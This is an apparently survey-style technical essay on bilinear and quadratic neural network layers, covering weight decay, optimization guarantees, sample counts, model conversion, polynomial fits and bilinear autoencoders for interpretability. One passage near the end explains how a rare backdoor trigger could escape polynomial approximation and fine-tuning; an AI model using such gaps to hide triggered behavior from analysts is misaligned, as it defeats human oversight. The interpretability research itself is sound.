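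The sum of the absolute eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix is its nuclear norm. Like every norm, it obeys the triangle inequality: the nuclear norm of a sum is at most the sum of the nuclear norms. Adding up all the hidden units therefore gives

½(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²) ≥ Σᵢ|λᵢ|,

where ‖L‖² is the sum of the squared entries of L and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the whole layer's Q. A wide enough layer can reach equality by giving each eigenvector v its own hidden unit, with l and r both of length √|λ| along v. So among all the layers that compute the same function, the cheapest one costs exactly the nuclear norm of Q. Weight decay on L and R thus acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on Q.

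This penalty sets small eigenvalues to zero. Suppose the unpenalized solution has eigenvalues 3, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1, and the data constrain every entry of Q equally. A nuclear-norm penalty of strength 0.5 moves each eigenvalue toward zero by up to 0.5, stopping if it reaches zero, which leaves 2.5, 0, 0 and 0. A penalty of the same strength on the squared entries of Q would divide each eigenvalue by 1.5 and leave all four nonzero. The effect of the nuclear-norm penalty fits the observation that weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvalues in digit classifiers.

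In practice, weight decay usually applies to the output weights too. The smallest penalty achievable by rescaling a unit without changing its output is then (3/2)(|a||l||r|)^(2/3), where a is the output weight. Two units with |a||l||r| = 1 have a total penalty of 3, while one unit with |a||l||r| = 2 has a penalty of about 2.4, so this favors few units more strongly than the nuclear norm, which penalizes both options equally.

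Even when there are only a few eigenvectors, they may not be meaningful. When two inputs never occur together, training can replace x₁² + x₂² with (x₁ + x₂)². The nuclear norm is 2 either way, but decay on the output weights penalizes the second function less and so favors the eigenvector that mixes the two inputs.

### Why gradient descent can reach a global minimum

The proofs mostly revolve around one matrix,

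G = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which is the gradient of the loss with respect to Q. Because the loss is convex in Q, G = 0 means that no quadratic function fits the n training examples better. When G is not zero, it indicates how to improve the network. Adding a small unit ε²(bᵀx)² changes the loss by about ε²bᵀGb, so an eigenvector of G with a negative eigenvalue is a useful unit to add, and one with a positive eigenvalue is a useful unit to subtract.

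Livni and colleagues turned this into a training algorithm. At each step, it computes the leading eigenvector of G, adds it to the network as a new hidden unit, and refits the output weights. The algorithm comes within ε of the loss of the best network with k units of bounded size after adding a number of units proportional to k²/ε, regardless of the number of inputs. In detecting pedestrians in image patches, a 40-unit network trained this way had a slightly lower error than one trained by stochastic gradient descent and took much less time to train.

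Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, used the same matrix, G, to analyze gradient descent on a network of fixed size. If training stops at a local minimum where two hidden units have input weights of zero and output weights of opposite sign, then G must be zero and the minimum is global. Otherwise G would have a nonzero eigenvalue, and one of the two units could lower the loss by growing along the corresponding eigenvector, which is impossible at a local minimum. The unit with the positive output weight could do this if the eigenvalue were negative, and the other unit could if it were positive.

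The theorem assumes at least d units of each sign, where d is the number of inputs, but it does not require any unit to be exactly zero. If the weight vectors of either group span the input space, a zero gradient forces G to be zero. Otherwise, each group contains a combination of units that can serve as the spare unit. The result holds for any dataset. Every saddle point has a direction in which the loss curves downward, so gradient descent from a random start does not get stuck at one.

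For a bilinear layer with one output, the condition amounts to k ≥ d. A layer like Shazeer's, with 768 inputs and 2,048 hidden units, would satisfy it easily. Experiments suggest that fewer units are enough. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues trained networks with 20 inputs on 100 examples generated by a random squared network. They estimated that gradient descent had a 50% chance of always reaching a global minimum at about 5.5 hidden units, roughly where the number of weights exceeds the number of examples.

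*On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) extended the result from the squared loss to any smooth convex loss, including the logistic loss for classification, and added weight decay. But its network has all output weights set to 1, so it cannot output a negative number. In this setting, d units suffice. With fewer, k units are enough for n examples if k(k + 1)/2 > n and a tiny random term is added to the loss. For 10,000 examples, that means 141 units. The proof works by counting dimensions. If the k weight vectors were linearly independent, they would impose more conditions on a certain matrix than the n examples can satisfy, so they must be linearly dependent.

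Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, studied data generated by a target network whose weight vectors span the input space. They proved that any network whose weight vectors don't span the space has a loss above a threshold, which they call an energy barrier. Every stationary point whose weight vectors do span the space is a global minimum, so gradient descent that starts below the barrier cannot get stuck at a worse stationary point. Starting below the barrier is difficult, however, because for a random target their initialization needs a number of hidden units proportional to the square of the input dimension. The assumption that the target's weight vectors span the input space also makes the result less useful for interpretability, since it excludes low-rank targets.

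### How many examples recovery takes

A network can reach zero training loss without learning the right function. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues showed that, with Gaussian inputs, their network can fit arbitrary labels when n is below a constant times d².

Gamarnik and colleagues show that every network that fits the training data perfectly is correct exactly when the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ span the space of symmetric matrices. Anyone can check this before training. For inputs drawn from a continuous distribution, it takes d(d + 1)/2 examples, one for each coefficient, or 295,296 when d = 768. Extra hidden units don't change this number, because a wider network that fits the data still has the same Q.

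A simpler target should need fewer examples. Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, studied targets with m* squared units, where m* can be much smaller than d, and a trained network with at least d units. All output weights are positive. For m* = 1, they proved that other perfect fits almost always exist when n is below 2d, while above 2d the target has a positive probability of being the only one. For larger m*, a heuristic count gave

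n = d(m* + 1) − ½m*(m* + 1),

and simulations with up to 16 inputs agreed. Overparameterization helps here. The paper cites concurrent work in which gradient descent needed about 7d examples to learn a one-unit target without it.

In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) derived exact results for large d when n grows in proportion to d² and m* in proportion to d. They converted weight decay into a nuclear-norm penalty and solved the resulting convex problem. Their formulas give the training error, the test error and the learned spectrum. The test error doesn't depend on the number of hidden units once there are at least d, provided the weight decay is adjusted to match. Gradient descent with 300 inputs followed the predicted curves closely.

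A network trained with very weak weight decay on noiseless labels recovers a narrow target with m units and d inputs from about 3m*d examples. With fewer than m*d/2 examples, it does no better than a constant guess. The error is 89% of its starting value with m*d examples and 31% with 2m*d. The table compares the requirements for a ten-unit target with 768 inputs, which has 7,635 free parameters.

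| What the examples guarantee | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Every perfect fit is correct, whatever the signs of the output weights | 295,296 |
| Every perfect fit with positive output weights is correct (Erba and colleagues) | about 151,000 |
| The perfect fit with the smallest weights is correct (Erba and colleagues) | about 23,000 |

With between 23,000 and 151,000 examples, many wrong functions fit the data perfectly, and weight decay selects the right one. This is the clearest theoretical reason to use weight decay in a layer meant to be interpreted.

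Erba and colleagues conclude that the heuristic count of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues is wrong when m* grows with d, because it can fall below d²/4, the number of random labels such a network can fit. But Erba and colleagues study a slightly different network, which subtracts each squared unit's average output, and this changes how many examples are needed. For example, suppose the target is always zero. Without the subtraction, a sum of squares is zero only if every term is, so d examples in general position force all the weights to zero. With the subtraction, positive and negative outputs can cancel, and ruling out other fits takes about d²/4 examples. The comparison with d²/4 therefore doesn't settle whether the heuristic count is right for networks without the subtraction, which it was meant for.

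*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) gives a closed formula for the lowest test error any method could achieve in this setting. When the labels are noisy and the target is narrow, the error of the network with weight decay eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, which Erba and colleagues identify as the optimal rate.

The learned spectrum is the one that would result from adding random noise to the target's Q, subtracting a constant from every eigenvalue, and setting the negative ones to zero. Eigenvalues in a trained network are therefore biased. If the constant is too small, some of the remaining eigenvectors are noise, so a sharp cutoff in the spectrum does not by itself show that every eigenvector above it reflects the target.

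### The order in which eigenvectors appear

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also showed that gradient descent on the weights produces a self-contained equation for Q, in which the rate of change is proportional to Q itself. A direction that is nearly absent therefore grows slowly at first. In the simplest case, where Q has the same eigenvectors as the target and one ignores an interaction through the trace, each eigenvalue follows

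dλ/dt = 4λ(λ* − λ),

where λ* is its target value. It grows exponentially at the rate 4λ*, then levels off. From a small start, an eigenvalue with a target of 0.1 takes roughly ten times as long to appear as one with a target of 1. A spectrum with few large eigenvalues can thus be a sign of short training as well as of a simple task.

*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) studies stochastic gradient descent on networks with quadratic activations and derives the limit of the whole error curve as the dimension grows. The simplified equation suggests how scaling laws can arise. If the target eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, then by time t the network has learned a number of directions roughly proportional to t. The remaining error is the sum of 1/j² over the directions it has not learned, which is about 1/t. The total error therefore falls as a power of training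 time, even though each direction follows an S-shaped curve.

### What carries over to trained bilinear layers

A bilinear layer with separate L and R matrices and one output can be rotated into squared units, so results for quadratic activations can apply to it. Erba and colleagues note that their results extend to output weights of 1 and −1 with at least d of each sign, which corresponds to a bilinear layer with at least d hidden units.

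Training the output weights as well does break the landscape theorems. Take one input and one hidden unit, with the loss

½(a·l·r − 1)² + 0.005(a² + l² + r²).

The loss is 0.015 at a = l = r = 1 and 0.5 when all three weights are zero. Zero is still a local minimum, because the gain from fitting the data is cubic in the weights, so for tiny weights it is smaller than the quadratic penalty from weight decay. If a is fixed at 1, the gain is also quadratic and is larger than the penalty. Random initialization usually starts away from zero, but a hidden unit that weight decay has shrunk far enough will not grow back.

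#### Many outputs

Several outputs share the same hidden units, which changes the problem from recovering a matrix to decomposing a tensor. The loss is still convex in the bilinear tensor B, but a spare hidden unit can improve only the combination of outputs it writes to. Giving each output its own d hidden units would restore the guarantee, but a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs would then need 589,824 hidden units, compared with Shazeer's 2,048.

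Borsoi and colleagues point out that computing a CP decomposition is NP-hard in general and also ill-posed. In a bilinear layer, this means that a best set of weights may not exist. Suppose two hidden units have to produce the outputs x₁x₂ and x₁x₄ + x₂x₃. They cannot do so exactly, but if they compute x₁x₂ and (x₁ + εx₃)(x₂ + εx₄), then subtracting the first from the second and dividing by ε gives

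x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + εx₃x₄.

The error vanishes as ε shrinks, while the output weights grow like 1/ε. Without weight decay, training could keep improving the fit indefinitely by making two large, nearly identical units cancel. An analyst reading the rows of L and R would find both units large and neither meaningful on its own. But multiple outputs can also make the hidden units unique, as Usevich and colleagues showed for small networks of squared units.

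#### Depth

The guarantees are much weaker for deep networks. The loss is convex in the coefficients of the final polynomial, so Livni and colleagues note that one can learn a network of fixed depth t in polynomial time by fitting all the coefficients directly. The time grows as a power of d^(2ᵗ), so this is impractical beyond a layer or two. They also proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every network of squared units whose depth grows like log d. This is a worst-case result, so ordinary training may still succeed on real tasks.

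*An Algorithm for Training Polynomial Networks* (2013), an earlier paper by the same group, gives an algorithm that builds a deep quadratic network one layer at a time and guarantees that the training error falls at every step. This result doesn't show what happens when gradient descent trains all the layers together, as in a χ-net or a transformer.

#### Real data

The theorems about local minima hold for any dataset, but those about recovery mostly assume Gaussian inputs or something similar. *Robust Generalization of Quadratic Neural Networks via Function Identification* (2021) states a more general condition. There must be a constant α > 0 such that

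E[(xᵀΔx)²] ≥ α‖Δ‖²

for every symmetric matrix Δ. In words, any change to Q must produce a noticeable change in the outputs on typical data. Pairs of features that never occur together, which are common in language models, violate the condition. No amount of data can determine the coefficient for their product, which then depends on initialization and weight decay.

### Training stability

A function has a global Lipschitz constant if a fixed number limits how fast its output can change anywhere. A ReLU MLP has one, but a nonzero bilinear layer does not, because the slope of xᵀQx is 2Qx, which grows with the input. For the function x², moving the input from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 0.21, while moving it from 100 to 100.1 changes it by about 20. RMSNorm solves this problem for a single layer by limiting the slope to 2√m times the largest absolute eigenvalue of Q, where m is the number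 of entries in the input.

A similar problem affects the weights during training. For the loss ¼(w² − 1)², gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reaches a minimum from w = 4. From w = 5, it moves to −7, then to 26.6, and diverges. With any fixed step size, gradient descent diverges if the starting weight is large enough, because the curvature of the loss grows with w².

Gamarnik and colleagues handle this by using the largest curvature, C, among weights whose loss is no higher than at the start. If the step size is below 1/(2C), the loss never rises, so the weights stay in this region. In the example, starting from w = 5 gives C = 74, so step sizes below about 0.0068 are safe. Their proof requires C to be finite, which is true because all their output weights are positive, so large units cannot cancel each other.

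For bilinear layers, C can be infinite. Multiplying l by 1,000 and dividing r by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but makes the curvature of the loss in r a million times larger. Training rarely creates such an imbalance, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps |l|² − |r|² constant for each hidden unit, and weight decay shrinks the difference toward zero. Weight decay also limits how large canceling units can grow.

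Every network with more than one layer of trained weights, including ReLU networks, has unbounded curvature in its weights. A bilinear layer makes this worse because it multiplies three weights together, while a ReLU MLP multiplies two. SwiGLU also multiplies three and grows quadratically for large positive gate values, yet developers routinely train large models with it. Instability is therefore a weak reason to prefer SwiGLU to a bilinear layer, as long as the model keeps its normalization.

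## Applying the analysis to models that were not built bilinear

Most people who want to understand a language model want to understand an existing one, whose MLPs probably use SwiGLU or another elementwise nonlinearity. Researchers have tried to apply the methods for bilinear layers to such models by retraining a model until the nonlinearity is gone, by fitting a polynomial to the unchanged model, and by describing its activations with quadratic features instead of directions. Each approach gives some exact results, but they describe the retrained model, the fitted polynomial or the features, not how the original model works on every input.

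### Fine-tuning the gate away

Swish has a parameter β, usually 1, and computes z · sigmoid(βz). Lowering β flattens the sigmoid, and at β = 0 it equals ½ everywhere. Swish then returns z/2, and SwiGLU becomes a bilinear layer, since the ½ merges into D. Rewriting the function as

z · sigmoid(βz) = z/2 + (z/2)·tanh(βz/2)

shows what the model loses: the first term stays and the second disappears. With β = 1, Swish returns 3.93 at z = 4 and −0.07 at z = −4, so the gate nearly closes for negative inputs. After conversion it returns 2 and −2. A hidden unit that passed on almost nothing at z = −4 now passes on as much as at z = 4, with the opposite sign, and the weights have to change to compensate.

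Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million. As a control, they trained the same model on the same text without changing β. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, or about 5% higher in perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking.

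The gap of 0.05 is roughly four times the gap of 0.012 between Shazeer's bilinear and SwiGLU models, which he trained from scratch. The models differ too much for a close comparison, but most of the 0.05 may come from the short conversion rather than from the bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues used one GPU, one schedule and about 0.013% as many tokens as the pretraining. They expected a better schedule and longer training to narrow the gap, but no larger conversion seems to have appeared since.

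Every MLP in the converted model has exact interaction matrices, but the other obstacles to analysis are the same as in a model trained with bilinear MLPs. Pearce and colleagues report only the converted model's loss, so it is unknown whether its eigenvectors are as easy to interpret as those of a model that was bilinear from the start.

### Fitting a polynomial to an ordinary MLP

Fitting a polynomial to an MLP doesn't change the model. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the polynomial that approximates an MLP's output with the smallest average squared error. They average the error over a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real inputs, which they argue adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two statistics.

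For a ReLU unit, the best linear fit multiplies the unit's weights by the probability that the unit is on. If the inputs have mean zero, the unit h = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) is on half the time, so the fit gives x₁ a weight of 0.5 whatever the value of x₂. A quadratic fit does better. When the sum s inside the ReLU has mean 0 and variance 1, the fit is approximately

ReLU(s) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5s + 0.2s².

This explains 97% of the variance in the unit's output, against 73% for the best linear fit.

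With a single Gaussian, the best fit for a whole layer is the sum of the fits for its hidden units. The result is a layer of squared units with the original matrix L, plus linear and constant terms, so the usual eigendecomposition applies. The method also covers gated layers such as SwiGLU, because a theorem in the paper reduces the averages the method needs to integrals over one variable. Higher degrees are possible in principle, but Belrose and Rigg consider degree 2 the practical limit. They concede that the method alone can do little to interpret a layer if the quadratic fit is poor.

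#### Accuracy on MNIST

On a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST, the quadratic fit explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. The input distribution was a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit.

Despite the paper's title, Belrose and Rigg computed this fit by gradient descent rather than from a closed formula. They started from the solution for independent Gaussian pixels and trained on samples from the mixture. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 squares and products, so for a mixture the formula requires solving a system with a matrix of about 95 billion entries. The problem is convex, so the result of gradient descent should be close to the true optimum.

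The 95% figure is partly expected, because a quadratic explains 97% of the variance of a single centered ReLU unit. The fit is much worse for units that are rarely on. If s has mean −2 and variance 1, the unit is on for 2.3% of inputs, and the best quadratic explains only 35% of its variance. A language model whose neurons fire rarely could therefore be much harder to approximate than a digit classifier. Belrose and Rigg suggest transformer MLPs as a next step but did not test any.

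The fits also show how the network changed during training. Between about 500 and 4,000 steps, the linear fit got steadily worse while the quadratic fit stayed about as good, so the network must have been adding largely quadratic structure. For the digit 3, the top eigenvector of the quadratic fit looked most like a 3 between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, before overfitting set in.

To check whether the fits describe the original network, Belrose and Rigg used the linear fit to attack that network. They removed the directions given by the singular vectors of the linear coefficients from the test images. Removing four directions pushed the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 dimensions, left its accuracy no better than chance, though people could still read the digits. This is good evidence because the intervention acts on the original network. But it tests the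 linear fit, which doesn't require bilinear analysis, and directions from any good linear classifier of the same digits might have worked as well.

Other approximations use different formulas for different inputs. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) trains a small gate that selects either the MLP or a linear map at each token position in a language model. The training labels are based on the model's loss with each option, and by construction they mark half of the positions as suitable for the linear map. Where the gate selects the linear map, the coefficients are easy to read, but the gate is another nonlinear function that would need to be explained.

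### A tensor for one input

In *TensorLens*, Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) write an entire transformer as a single tensor, with no retraining and no assumption about the inputs. They run the model on a text and freeze everything that depends on that text: the attention weights, the normalization divisors and the effect of each nonlinearity. For ReLU, this means recording which units are on (Sharkey's "modifier"). The remaining computation is linear, so all the layers multiply into one tensor that maps the entries at all input positions to the entries at all output positions.

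The tensor exactly reproduces the model's output on the text it came from, provided bias terms are included. A different text has a different tensor, so the method gives no coefficients that hold for all inputs.

Even close to the original input, the tensor can be inaccurate. If a layer computes x², the frozen version at x = 3 multiplies its input by 3. At x = 3.1 it gives 9.3, whereas the true value is 9.61, so it captures only about half of the change. An ordinary derivative would give 9.6. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the input changes from X to X + E,

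‖T(X + E) − F(X + E)‖ ≤ ‖T‖‖E‖ + ‖F(X + E) − F(X)‖,

where F is the model and T is the tensor computed at X. The last term is the full change in the model's own output. Any linear map that is correct at X satisfies the same kind of bound, so it is no evidence that T predicts what the model does nearby.

The tensor is still useful for finding which tokens influenced an output. When Atad and colleagues masked the tokens it ranked highest, the final representations of image and text encoders changed more than with earlier ways of combining attention maps. The advantage was less clear in language models that predict the next token. Atad and colleagues also averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as a profession and its typical workplace, and applied the average to new examples. For most relations in Pythia-1B, the average predicted the model's top answer more often than an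 existing linear method did, but for some, such as the typical age for an occupation, it was close to guessing. Memory limited the experiments to models of around a billion parameters and fairly short texts.

### Quadratic features

Bilinear autoencoders describe a model's activations, as SAEs do, but their features are not limited to single directions. If the activations for different years in a date lie along a curve, for example, a single direction describes the year poorly. An SAE has to cover the curve with several features, none of which represents years in general.

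In a bilinear autoencoder, each feature (or "latent") is a quadratic form zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx. For example, the latent x₁² + x₂² has the same value at every point on a circle, so one latent can represent the circle. Projections onto the latent's two eigenvectors give the position on the circle, and a sphere requires three eigenvectors. Adding latents gives another quadratic form, so a group of them can describe a more complicated surface, and an analyst can work out the surface's shape from the autoencoder's weights.

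The encoder is a bilinear layer trained on the model's activations x. The decoder reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which holds all products of two entries of x, as the sum of zᵢWᵢ over the latents zᵢ. At a width of 1,024, this matrix has about a million entries, but training does not require computing it, because the error depends only on |x|, the latents and a table of inner products between the Wᵢ. Like a bilinear layer without biases, the autoencoder gives the same output for x and −x.

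#### Models and reconstruction

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, mainly studied layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. They repeated the experiments on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, where reconstruction errors were about 20% higher. In the 2026 paper on bilinear autoencoders, Dooms and colleagues moved to Qwen3.5-0.8B, with further tests on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. They compared three kinds of latent:

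| Latent | Form of Wᵢ | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | one squared direction | highest |
| Composite | a few squared directions from a shared list | middle |
| Quadratic | unrestricted | lowest |

The order was the same in all the tested layers of Qwen3.5, as expected, because each kind of latent is a special case of the next. The ranks of the latents are more informative. Five eigenvectors captured most composite latents well, but the unrestricted latents used many directions, so training doesn't produce simple latents unless it is constrained to.

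Both papers report that bilinear autoencoders reconstruct xxᵀ better than an ordinary TopK SAE in most layers. The comparison favors the bilinear autoencoders because the SAE was trained to reconstruct x, not xxᵀ. In the 2026 paper, the SAE could also use only 32 features at a time, while a bilinear autoencoder has no cutoff and lets all 8,192 latents contribute a little. When Dooms and Gauderis imposed a cutoff, they had to keep more than 500 latents active to get competitive results. The bilinear autoencoders were trained on only about 8 million tokens, far fewer than the SAEs of Pearce and colleagues.

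#### Curves and clusters

Some of the latents look convincing. In Qwen3, one arranges the first digits of years in a circle. In Qwen3.5, one is positive for "for instance" and "for example" and negative for "for" in other contexts. These are selected cases. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and saw nonlinear structure in roughly half. One of the first few latents, which they did not select, responded both to words like "global" and to words like "believe", probably because the two groups happen to share a subspace.

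The plots can also mislead. Plotting only the inputs for which x₁² + x₂² is large makes even a shapeless cloud of points look like a ring, because the middle is missing. Dooms and Gauderis plotted the most active quarter of their inputs and warn about such illusory gaps. The order of the tokens around a curve is therefore better evidence than the curve's shape.

#### Stability across runs

We can compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights, without test inputs. In the 2025 paper, autoencoders that differed only in their random seed were more than 99% similar as a whole. In the 2026 paper, autoencoders with similar sparsity penalties had more than 90% agreement as a whole, but only 15–50% agreement between individual latents.

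The high overall agreement may reflect the data more than the model's concepts. Without a sparsity penalty or a restriction on the latents, training amounts to a principal component analysis of the products xⱼxₖ, which normally has the same best solution regardless of how training starts. Dooms and colleagues conclude that which latents are true matters less than which are interpretable. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but one training run is not enough evidence to claim that the model "has" a particular latent.

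#### The link to the model's own weights

The value and shape of a latent are exact for any activation, but latents, like SAE features, depend on the training text and don't explain how the model computes anything. In a bilinear MLP, latents would be directly linked to the layer's output xᵀQx. This output is linear in xxᵀ, so replacing xxᵀ with its reconstruction gives a weighted sum of latents, with one weight per latent instead of one per pair of features. The weight of zᵢ is the inner product of Q and Wᵢ. A SwiGLU layer has no such formula. Both papers leave it to future work to test whether changing a latent changes the model's behavior as expected.

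### Whether findings hold for the original model

A low average error doesn't guarantee that a converted or approximated model works like the original. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* provides some evidence of this for gates. Models trained with SwiGLU and with MemGLU, whose gate does not keep growing for large positive inputs, reached similar losses but used their MLPs differently. The paper attributes this to training, which adapts the layer to whatever gate it has. A converted model starts from the original's weights, so it may stay closer to the original than two separately trained models are to each other. But its weights still have to adapt to the gate's removal, so a circuit found afterwards could be a product of the conversion.

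Rare behavior is the hardest case. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(s − 6), where s normally has mean 0 and variance 1, and a backdoor's trigger raises s to 20, so the unit outputs 14. Under the Gaussian assumption, the unit is active on only about one in a billion inputs. Those inputs barely affect the fitted quadratic, which predicts about 0.000001 for the trigger. Fine-tuning may also lose the behavior, since the training objective doesn't require the converted model to keep it if the trigger never appears in the 400 million tokens. TensorLens would reproduce the output exactly, but only if the user already had the trigger.

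If a behavior is common enough to test, experiments on the original model can settle whether a finding from the converted model holds there. Someone who finds an eigenvector in a converted TinyLlama could remove the same direction from the unconverted model's activations and see whether the predicted effect occurs. Belrose and Rigg tested a linear fit to a digit classifier by attacking the original ReLU network. No comparable test seems to exist for a converted language model.

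## The argument for adopting bilinear architectures

Converting an existing model, or fitting a polynomial to it, gives exact coefficients for something other than the original. The alternative is to build models with bilinear layers from the start. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Elementwise nonlinearities are a main obstacle to understanding neural networks.
2. Bilinear layers remove this obstacle exactly.
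3. An exact algebraic description of a network leads to understanding.
4. The switch costs little performance.
5. Someone would use the resulting models, or what researchers learn from them carries over to other models.

### Is the nonlinearity the obstacle?

When Sharkey proposed bilinear layers in 2023, most researchers would have agreed that ordinary MLPs were hard to interpret. Cammarata recalls that in a study from that year, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

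Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs as it learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata says, depends on what counts as one job.

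Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues ran more quantitative tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with SwiGLU layers. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given only that description, a judge model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely.

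Interpretable neurons don't guarantee short explanations. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each pass and the loss rose by only 2.9%, but they measured this on one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A complete account of one prediction would therefore get longer with scale, even if every neuron had an obvious meaning.

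The best reason to want a bilinear layer's pair coefficients is still that they hold for every input. A description based on text can fit every passage the agents examined and still fail on a kind of input they never saw. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the new results by recalling that interpretability was partly meant to predict problematic behavior before anyone encounters it.

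The shape of the nonlinearity may also matter more than its presence. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tried to use a model's weights to identify the inputs that drive a hidden unit most strongly. With GELU, the method recovered 58.9% of a unit's eight strongest inputs, and on long lists it did worse than chance. With sigmoid or softplus, it was as accurate as possible along the whole list. Both functions always rise with their input, so whatever raises the sum inside the unit also raises its output, while GELU falls slightly before it rises.

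Sigmoid and softplus are elementwise nonlinearities, so we can still tell which inputs drive a unit that uses one, but not by how much, because that depends on all the other inputs. By contrast, a bilinear unit's coefficients are exact, but (lᵀx)(rᵀx) rises with lᵀx only when rᵀx is positive, so neither row alone ranks the inputs. Oskin did not test a polynomial layer, and it is unclear how one would score.

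Elementwise nonlinearities prevent exact calculation from the weights. But the stronger claim that they are a main reason people don't understand language models seems less plausible than it did in 2023.

### What the products leave in place

The algebra behind the second premise is sound for a single layer, but a whole model still contains softmax and RMSNorm unless the designer replaces them too.

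Many large models use a mixture of experts, which adds a further complication. Each layer has several MLPs ("experts"), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Riggs, who argues for tensor transformers, accepts that this choice is not a tensor network but thinks it adds only a little to the number of possible paths. However, if the router picks two of eight experts, each layer has 28 possible combinations, and ten such layers have about 3 × 10¹⁴, each with its own polynomial. Analysts could still decompose each expert exactly or follow the path that one token took, but a claim about all inputs would also have to cover the router.

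### Exact but still hard to understand

Riggs's experience is the most direct evidence on whether exact algebra leads to understanding. In September 2026, Riggs described trying to work out how tensor networks solve one language task and a few toy algorithmic problems. Despite the mathematical advantages, Riggs found the work "STILL REALLY HARD" and could not yet interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small.

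Riggs still thinks tensor transformers are worth studying, because a researcher who fails to understand one is fundamentally confused about an object that is at least easy to analyze. That is a fair argument for studying these models, but the difficulties are hard to reconcile with the claim that nonlinearities are the main obstacle. If they were, removing them should have made toy tasks much easier. One researcher's difficulties don't settle the matter, but nobody has yet reported that removing nonlinearities made a language model much easier to understand.

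In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) want an explanation to be faithful, short, and made of parts that people can describe separately and that combine into the whole. To be faithful, the explanation of each part must contain enough information to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen error. For example, "a mathematical function" is a true description of a layer, but it fails this standard because nobody could reconstruct the layer from it.

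They measure length in bits and split it into two quantities. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the parts and their connections. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to translate the parts into terms a person understands, which depends on the person.

The worked example is a linear classifier that turns 64 inputs into four scores, two for animals and two for colors. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in a diagram of the model counts as 16. As one matrix with 256 weights, the classifier takes 2,096 bits to describe. A version that sends some of the inputs through a shared bottleneck of four numbers takes 1,824. The color scores don't need the bottleneck, and removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744. This last description is also clearer, since animals and colors now have separate paths.

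#### Does a tensor qualify?

The bilinear tensor B is faithful to the layer but far too long. For a layer of the size Shazeer trained, B has 96 times as many entries as L, R and D together, and merging the duplicate coefficients only halves this ratio. By the standard of Gauderis and colleagues, the written-out tensor is a worse explanation than a list of the weights.

Eigenvectors can shorten the description of this layer. Each one takes 769 numbers, including its eigenvalue, so a list for all 768 outputs is shorter than the weights if no output needs more than seven eigenvectors. For the features of a trained language model, the description can be as long as the weights. Pearce and colleagues' TinyStories layer has a dictionary of 2,048 output features. Two eigenvectors for each feature, plus the features' own directions, come to about 3.15 million numbers, as many as the layer's weights.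 That description is also less faithful than the weights, since two eigenvectors only approximate each feature's activation.

An analyst who cares about only one feature can work with two eigenvectors and their eigenvalues, which take 1,026 numbers, instead of 131,328 pair coefficients. Someone still has to interpret the eigenvectors, though, and Gauderis and colleagues warn that mathematical simplicity does not guarantee human understanding.

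They connect the two costs through a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, it holds that people can understand most of the important behavior of a system that has learned good explanations. The hope that compression will produce readable parts depends on this conjecture, but their theorems don't. They mention tensor networks only under future work, as a promising way to measure faithfulness and length efficiently.

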